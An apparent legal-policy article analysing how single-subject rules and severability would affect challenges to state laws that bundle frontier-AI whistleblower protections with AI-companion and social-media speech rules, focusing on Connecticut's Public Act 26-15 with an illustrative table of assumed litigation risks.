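In Ohio, amending a provision later can protect it from a one-subject challenge to the bill that enacted it. The state's 2019 budget bill barred health-care providers from soliciting crime and accident victims for 30 days and kept the victims' phone numbers out of public records. Chiropractors and others sued under the one-subject rule and the state's free-speech guarantee. While the case was pending, the legislature amended both provisions in later bills. In *Allied Health & Chiropractic, L.L.C. v. State*, the Ohio Supreme Court held unanimously on August 27, 2026, that courts must judge the amended versions independently of any defect in the budget bill. Shanahan (2026) stressed that the amendments had changed the challenged provisions themselves. In a 2001 case, the legislature had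 amended only neighboring text, and the court had refused to treat the invalid provision as re-enacted.

The lower appeals court did not decide the chiropractors' free-speech claim because it had already ruled for them under the single-subject rule. A single-subject challenge to a statute that combines frontier AI rules with speech rules could similarly delay a ruling on whether the speech rules violate the First Amendment.

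Iowa sets a stricter deadline for challengers, because its courts treat defects in a bill's subject or title as cured once the law becomes part of the state's code. Minnesota asked its courts to adopt this "codification rule" in the trigger case, since the Caucus had sued three months too late to satisfy it. The state counted 15 other states with such a rule. The Caucus replied that most of them have a much narrower version, which requires the legislature itself to re-enact the code. Larkin left the choice to the Minnesota Supreme Court.

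### How often do these challenges succeed?

Most challenges on this ground fail. Courts in many states, including Illinois and Minnesota, read "subject" generously and intervene only when a violation is clear. According to Briffault, Minnesota courts had found only five violations in 148 years by 2005, and Maryland courts had found two in 139 years by 1990. Yet KAXE (2025) reports that Castro noted Minnesota's Supreme Court alone had considered dozens of such cases since 1857.

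These figures are old, and violations have become more common in recent decades. One study found 102 cases involving the rule in 2016, but that count does not show how many challengers won. A 2011 study by Michael Gilbert found a statistically significant relationship between judges' ideology and their votes, particularly in cases about fundamental values. A challenge to a law on children, AI and free speech could easily be such a case.

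Briffault supports a good deal of deference because vote trading can be useful. When a proposal lacks a majority because most legislators are indifferent to it, a trade lets the few who care strongly get it passed. A rule on reporting stolen model weights could well be such a proposal. He also points out that some complex problems need a comprehensive bill.

### Has anyone tried this against an AI law?

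No one appears to have brought a single-subject claim against an AI statute. xAI relied on federal constitutional provisions in its complaint against Colorado's AI act (PPC Land, 2026), and it relies on the First and Fifth Amendments in its suit over California's AB 2013. A single-subject claim would have been weak against either law because each had a single topic.

Under *Pennhurst v. Halderman* (1984), federal courts cannot order state officials to obey state law, so a single-subject suit against those officials belongs in state court. Challengers may therefore bring the claim after a federal suit. Minnesota construction groups lost a federal case against a worker-classification law in the state's 2024 omnibus bill. In March 2026 they sued again in state court under the single-subject rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Builder Groups Sue Again to Block Worker Status Law* (2026).

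Ohio's parental-consent law for social media may be open to a similar second suit, because the legislature passed it as part of the state budget and NetChoice has so far fought it in federal court. The state could cite a 2016 decision in which the Ohio Supreme Court let a budget bill include rules on selling and privatizing prisons. The court reasoned that the prison rules would save or raise money, which is harder to argue about a parental-consent requirement.

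## How would Connecticut's 2026 law hold up if its speech rules were struck down?

If a court struck down the rules on AI companions and social media in Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, the section on frontier developers would very probably stay in force. Connecticut has no single-subject rule, so a challenger who wanted to invalidate the whole act would have to persuade a court that its parts depend on one another. The text gives that argument little support because the frontier section has its own definitions and penalty and took effect on October 1, 2026, before the other two sets of rules.

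The act has no severability clause, so it relies on the general presumption of severability in section 1-3 of the General Statutes.

### What the act contains

The Connecticut General Assembly's published text has 39 sections, fewer than half of which regulate private companies. The rest set up courses, studies and pilot programs or govern state agencies.

| Sections | Subject | Effective date | Enforcement |
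|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notice of the terms of AI subscriptions | October 1, 2026 | Attorney general; unfair trade practice |
| 2 | Whistleblowers at frontier developers | October 1, 2026; internal reporting channel due by January 1, 2027 | Attorney general; up to $1,000 per violation |
| 4–6 | AI companions | January 1, 2027 | Attorney general; unfair trade practice |
| 7–12 | Software for hiring and other employment decisions | October 1, 2026, with duties for tools in use from October 1, 2027 | Attorney general; unfair trade practice |
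| 13–14 | Use of such software is no defense to a discrimination claim | October 1, 2026 | Existing discrimination law |
| 15 | Marking of AI-generated images, audio and video | October 1, 2026 | Attorney general; unfair trade practice |
| 26 | Employers disclose whether large layoffs relate to AI | October 1, 2026 | None in the section |
| 39 | Social media feeds, alerts, default settings and warnings | January 1, 2028 | Unfair trade practice |
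| Others | Education, research, pilot programs, state agencies' use of AI | Various | Mostly none |

Section 2 bars a frontier developer from having any policy or contract that lets it punish employees for activity that Connecticut's older whistleblower law protects. The section further protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, such as the theft of model weights or a loss of control that injures someone. A developer may not let managers retaliate against a covered employee who reported an issue and reasonably believes it points to a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

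Large frontier developers must also set up a channel for anonymous reports. They must update the reporting employee on the investigation and share the reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. These reports stay inside the company, unlike the incident reports that developers must send to the government in California, New York and Illinois. Apart from the updates to employees, section 2 compels only a notice of employees' rights, much like the labor-law posters in many break rooms.

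The fine of up to $1,000 is negligible for a company with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer is more likely to worry about an injunction, which the attorney general can also seek and which takes effect even during an appeal.

Section 33 starts a pilot program in July 2027 in which up to five approved organizations will check AI models against safety standards. Developers don't have to take part, so the program is not comparable to the audit requirement in Illinois.

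For all users, the companion rules require the operator to have and publish a protocol for detecting signs of suicide, self-harm or violence. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from claiming to be human. If users could mistake the companion for a person, the operator must tell them it isn't one, for example at least once an hour for minors and every three hours for adults. For minors, section 6 also requires measures to prevent the companion from encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, engaging in romantic or sexual interaction, or using manipulative techniques to keep the child talking.

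Section 15 requires the makers of popular image, audio and video generators to embed data about a file's origin, but not to add a visible label.

Section 39 combines several rules that other states have passed separately. A platform needs a parent's consent before it gives a minor a personalized feed. By default, it must also block alerts to minors about such feeds between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. and limit minors to one hour of the feed a day. When a user first opens the platform each day, it must show a health warning that fills at least 75% of the screen for 30 seconds and that the user can't dismiss. It must show a smaller warning after three hours of use and every hour after that. A platform doesn't have to show the warnings to anyone it has reasonably determined to be an adult.

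Only the attorney general can enforce the companion and marking rules. Section 39 has no such restriction, and Connecticut's consumer law lets people sue if they lose money or property because of an unfair trade practice. Private suits over feeds and warnings therefore look possible, although few users could show that a free service had caused them such a loss.

### What do the frontier section and the speech rules share?

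Section 2, which covers frontier developers, shares very little with the companion rules. It has its own definitions of "foundation model", "frontier developer" and even "person", and takes its definition of "employee" from the older whistleblower law. The companion rules take their definition of artificial intelligence from section 17, which creates an online AI academy, but section 2 doesn't use that definition.

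The penalties are separate too. Violating a speech rule is an unfair trade practice, while violating section 2 carries its own fine. The attorney general enforces both, but he can enforce either without relying on his powers under the other.

The speech rules depend much more on one another. Section 6 prohibits AI companions from optimizing engagement in a way that disregards the section's six other limits, so this rule would prohibit nothing if those limits were struck down. Section 39 requires platforms to report each year how many users had a parent's consent to a personalized feed, and platforms would have little to count without the rule requiring that consent.

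Some companies have to obey both kinds of rules. The definition of a companion covers a chatbot that gives human-like responses and can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Its exceptions include tools used only for tasks such as customer service or productivity. Several frontier developers operate general-purpose assistants that remember their users, and these could well be covered. Such a company could challenge the companion rules and section 2 in the same suit, but would gain little from defeating a whistleblower rule with a $1,000 fine.

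### What NetChoice objected to

NetChoice (2026) testified against the bill on March 3, arguing that the companion rules restricted speech by content. It criticized a ban on companions that can put validating a child's beliefs above "factual accuracy", saying the ban would make the state decide what is true in conversations about religion or personal values. It also objected to penalties of up to $25,000 and a private right to sue.

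The legislature removed all of these from the companion rules. It also replaced the test of whether a companion was "capable of" harmful output with a requirement that operators take preventive measures. On May 6, NetChoice (2026) still asked Governor Lamont to veto the bill, writing that the changes had not fixed the bill's fundamental defects.

The veto letter makes its main First Amendment arguments against section 39. NetChoice regards personalized feeds as the platforms' own protected expression. But the Ninth Circuit let California enforce a similar feed rule in 2025, so Connecticut's limit on feeds is not easy to challenge. The state's default limit of one hour a day may be easier to challenge, since a federal judge blocked Virginia's one-hour limit in February 2026.

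NetChoice's case against the health warning is partly strong and partly overstated. Its letter objects that the warning asserts a contested causal link between social media and poor mental health. But the required text attributes the message to the Surgeon General, describes social media as "associated with" harm and acknowledges that it "may have benefits for some young users". This wording makes the warning easier to defend as factual.

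The size and duration are harder to defend. NetChoice cites a 2019 case in which the Ninth Circuit ruled against San Francisco's requirement that warnings about sugary drinks fill 20% of an advertisement. Connecticut's first warning fills 75% of the screen and locks it for half a minute. The San Francisco ruling doesn't bind courts in Connecticut, but the state would need a convincing reason for requiring such a large warning.

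NetChoice also called the companion rules vague because a chatbot that responds with empathy might seem to be building a "romantic bond". The act reduces this problem by covering only techniques intended to prolong the conversation. But an operator could still reasonably wonder how much praise counts as "excessively praising" a child.

Neither document claims that section 2 violates the First Amendment. NetChoice called the section's definition of "catastrophic risk" unconstitutionally vague, but that is a due process argument. It argued that almost any capable model could fit the definition because misuse is always foreseeable in theory. It added that developers must decide whether their systems trigger the duties on whistleblower reports.

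Computing power determines which developers the law's frontier AI section covers, and revenue determines which of them need a reporting channel. The term "catastrophic risk" mainly affects which employees and reports the section protects. Its definition requires mass harm from a single incident and excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form.

Some uncertainty remains because two managers could disagree about whether a risk was "foreseeable and material". But a developer can avoid most of the danger by not punishing the employee who raised the risk.

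NetChoice described the rules on employment software and content marking as duplicative or poorly matched to other standards, but did not make a separate First Amendment argument against either. It supported the AI academy and the workforce programs, and suggested passing sections 16 to 32 as a separate bill. Those sections include section 26, which requires employers to disclose whether layoffs are related to AI.

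NetChoice proposed splitting the bill, so it would be in an awkward position if it later argued that the act's parts can't be separated. But its proposal is not evidence of what legislators wanted.

### Has anyone sued?

No one appears to have challenged Public Act 26-15 in court. NetChoice's website listed no cases against Connecticut on November 13, 2026, when Foster announced NetChoice's suit over New York's health warnings. NetChoice next sued New York and Vermont, as Dickerson (2026) reported on November 25 in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*.

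No one has sued over section 39, probably because it takes effect so late. NetChoice sued New York about seven weeks before that state's warning law was due to take effect. If it follows the same schedule in Connecticut, it will sue in the fall of 2027. The companion rules take effect sooner, on January 1, 2027, so the lack of a suit over them is slightly better evidence of the industry's priorities.

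A suit filed in September 2026 challenges a different Connecticut law, though it could easily be mistaken for a challenge to this act. Law360's *Spokeo Says Conn. Privacy Law Targets Protected Speech* reports that Spokeo and other people-search companies sued the state's attorney general over a law that lets consumers delete online profiles containing their personal information. The companies argue that the law singles out publishers of publicly available material and imposes "draconian penalties" for speech.

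Public Act 26-15 does not give consumers a right to delete such profiles. The suit almost certainly concerns Public Act 26-64, a privacy law that began as Senate Bill 4 and Lamont signed the same day. According to Proskauer's *From Data Brokers to DNA* (2026), that law expands deletion rights, creates a deletion system for data brokers and narrows an exception for publicly available information. Mintz's *Connecticut Adopts Far-Reaching Amendments* (2026) also notes the change to the exception, on which many organizations had relied.

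If Spokeo wins, a court may have to decide what is left of the privacy act, but it will have no reason to consider whistleblowers at AI developers. If the legislature had combined the two bills, the same suit would have challenged part of a mixed statute. The case could still matter indirectly by showing how a federal judge in Connecticut applies section 1-3.

Anyone challenging Public Act 26-15 in court would face a more committed defender than xAI faced in Colorado. Attorney General William Tong wrote the act with the governor and State Senator James Maroney, according to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont. His office has also publicized the new consumer rights that began in October, in *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026). He is therefore less likely to promise a court that he won't enforce the act.

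### If a court struck down the companion and warning rules

If a judge held that the companion rules and the health warning violate the First Amendment, a developer could argue that section 2 must be struck down too.

Section 1-3 creates a presumption that section 2 survives, so the developer would have to show both that section 2 depends on the invalid rules and that the legislature would not have passed it alone.

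The developer would have great difficulty showing that section 2, the frontier section, depends on the speech rules. A company can protect whistleblowers whether or not chatbots have to avoid romance with teenagers. Section 2 also took effect three months before the companion rules and fifteen months before the warning, so the legislature planned for a period in which it would operate without either. The developer could reply that lawmakers only wanted to give chatbot and social media companies time to prepare, but the schedule still shows that section 2 can work without those rules.

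Legislative intent gives the developer a somewhat stronger argument, but the history of the health warning helps the state. The governor and the attorney general announced the social media rules as a separate proposal in January 2026 (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, *Governor Lamont and Attorney General Tong Announce Legislation*, 2026). The attorney general described the warning as an addition to legislation proposed the year before. NetChoice's March testimony on Senate Bill 5 criticized the definition of catastrophic risk but didn't mention feeds or warnings, which suggests that the bill regulated frontier developers before the social media rules were added.

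The companion rules were also in the bill by March, so this argument doesn't work for them. The committee votes don't help either. Three committees approved the bill, according to the Connecticut General Assembly, but they voted on it as a whole.

A developer could suggest that Governor Lamont may have accepted the AI rules in exchange for the social media rules he wanted. In 2025, the Senate substantially weakened an earlier AI bill, Senate Bill 2, after his administration expressed concerns about state-by-state regulation. In 2026, an AI bill became law with his social media proposal in it.

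That story is plausible, but it doesn't show that legislators would have rejected section 2. Lamont's concerns were about AI regulation in general, and the sequence of events doesn't show what anyone thought about whistleblowers. The governor's announcement didn't mention them. A challenger might cite this omission as a sign that nobody cared about section 2, but the challenger has to show that the legislature would have refused to pass it, and the omission is poor evidence of that.

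A court might not have to strike down all of the speech rules. Section 39 sets the warning's text in one part and its size and timing in another. If only the size and timing were unconstitutional, a court could remove them and leave a duty to display a "clear and conspicuous" warning, though platforms would have to guess how often to show it. Similarly, the rule that an AI companion must not claim to be human could stand if a court struck down the limits on what it may say to children.

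### Changing one feature at a time

How the law is drafted can greatly affect the risk to its frontier section. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a court strikes down a speech rule and, if it does, a 5% chance that it also finds the frontier section inseparable from that rule. The frontier section then has a 3% chance of being struck down for this reason (60% of 5%). If the chance of inseparability is 30% instead, that risk rises to 18%.

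The table applies the same calculation to other versions of the act. Its percentages are all assumptions chosen to illustrate the effect of the drafting, not estimates based on past cases.

| Version of the act | Assumed chance that a speech rule falls | Assumed chance of inseparability if it does | Chance that the frontier section falls as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As enacted | 60% | 5% | 3% |
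| No severability clause and no section 1-3 | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| One reporting duty for both subjects | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| One coverage definition for both subjects | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Inseverability clause | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Separate bills | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |

Suppose section 2 shared a coverage definition with section 4 and protected whistleblowers at companies that operate "artificial intelligence companions". Section 4's definition excludes chatbots in video games, but only if they can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A judge could find that this distinction depends on content, so a developer could use NetChoice's argument from the Design Code case to challenge the whistleblower protection.

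Even if that argument failed, striking down the definition could leave section 2 without meaning. The shared definition would also be bad policy, because it exempts a company that licenses a model to others and leaves them to decide how to use it. Some of the engineers best placed to warn of a catastrophe might lose their protection.

Section 5 of the act requires a companion operator to publish a suicide-prevention protocol, while the reports under section 2 are internal and come from employees. Because these duties are separate, a court would not have to divide them. If the act had instead required one annual report on both a companion's effects on children and a model's catastrophic risks, a court could divide that duty if the statute listed the two subjects separately, but not if it required a single assessment of "all serious harms".

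The act has no severability clause, but section 1-3 makes the omission fairly harmless. Without section 1-3, the state would lose the presumption that the act's provisions are severable, but it would still have evidence that they are, including the separate definitions and effective dates. The risk to the frontier AI rules would probably rise only a little.

If the act had an inseverability clause under which striking down any one of sections 2, 4 to 6 and 39 would invalidate them all, the frontier section would be as vulnerable as the weakest speech rule. A court would presumably follow that clause over the general presumption of severability in section 1-3. The risk would be twenty times that of the enacted version, even though the text of section 2 would be the same.

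If chatbot rules and whistleblower protections were passed as separate bills, a ruling against the chatbot act would ordinarily leave the whistleblower act in force. The risk remains in unusual cases, such as when one bill takes effect only if the other does, or when the bills were openly negotiated as a package, like California's two redevelopment bills.

The table assumes one vulnerable speech rule, but a mixed statute may have several. If there were three, each with an independent 60% chance of being struck down, the chance that at least one would be struck down is about 94%. The frontier section's risk would then rise from 3% to just under 5% if the chance of inseparability were 5%, and from 18% to 28% if it were 30%. Extra speech rules therefore add much less risk when the frontier section is easy to separate. The outcomes would not actually be independent, since a judge who rejects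 one rule on children's use of chatbots is more likely to reject the next.

The calculation also leaves out delay. If the attorney general agreed to pause the whole act during a suit, section 2 would go unenforced even if it had no chance of being struck down.

### Severability in the laws that cover only frontier developers

California's SB 53 has a standard severability clause, which preserves any provision or application that can take effect without an invalid one. The clause doesn't name particular provisions, so it would not be conclusive evidence of what the legislature wanted if a court struck down, say, the requirement to publish risk summaries.

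Illinois's general severability statute supports SB 315 much as section 1-3 supports Connecticut's act. New York courts would apply their usual test to the RAISE Act with or without a severability clause.

Section 2 of Connecticut's law would hold up reasonably well even if one of its own terms were invalid. If a court accepted NetChoice's vagueness argument and struck down the definition of "catastrophic risk," the developer would no longer have to maintain the special reporting channel, and covered employees would lose their extra protection. But the ban on policies that punish activity protected by the older whistleblower law doesn't use the term, so it could survive.

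### What drafters can protect

Connecticut's legislature could have declared that it would have enacted section 2 without sections 4 to 6, 15 and 39. A challenger would then have had almost no argument that the legislature passed these sections together as a bargain. The declaration would not protect section 2 if that section used a definition that a court had struck down, or if the section were itself too vague.

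Connecticut's drafters gave the frontier provision its own definitions and penalties, which protect it from defects elsewhere in the act. The main drawback is some repetition. A company that has to obey all the rules can still challenge each of them, but it would have to find a separate flaw in the frontier provision.

An early effective date helps the provision survive because it is evidence that the provision can work alone, and because developers may already have complied by the time anyone sues over the other rules. Writing a reporting procedure is a one-time task, so a developer that has done it has less reason to fight the requirement. But an early date does not prevent a later injunction or repeal.

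Section 2 leaves other legal remedies in place, so an employee would still have any claim available under the older whistleblower law during an agreed pause in enforcement. But the pause could prevent the state from collecting fines or forcing a developer to set up its reporting channel.

Separate bills would best protect the frontier provision from a ruling against the speech rules, but a whistleblower bill with no rules on children might never reach a vote. If combining the two substantially raises the chance of passage and adds only a few percentage points of litigation risk, a legislator who cares mainly about the frontier provision could reasonably prefer the mixed statute. Combining them is much harder to justify if they share a coverage definition, and an inseverability clause would defeat the purpose by voiding the frontier provision along with the speech rules.
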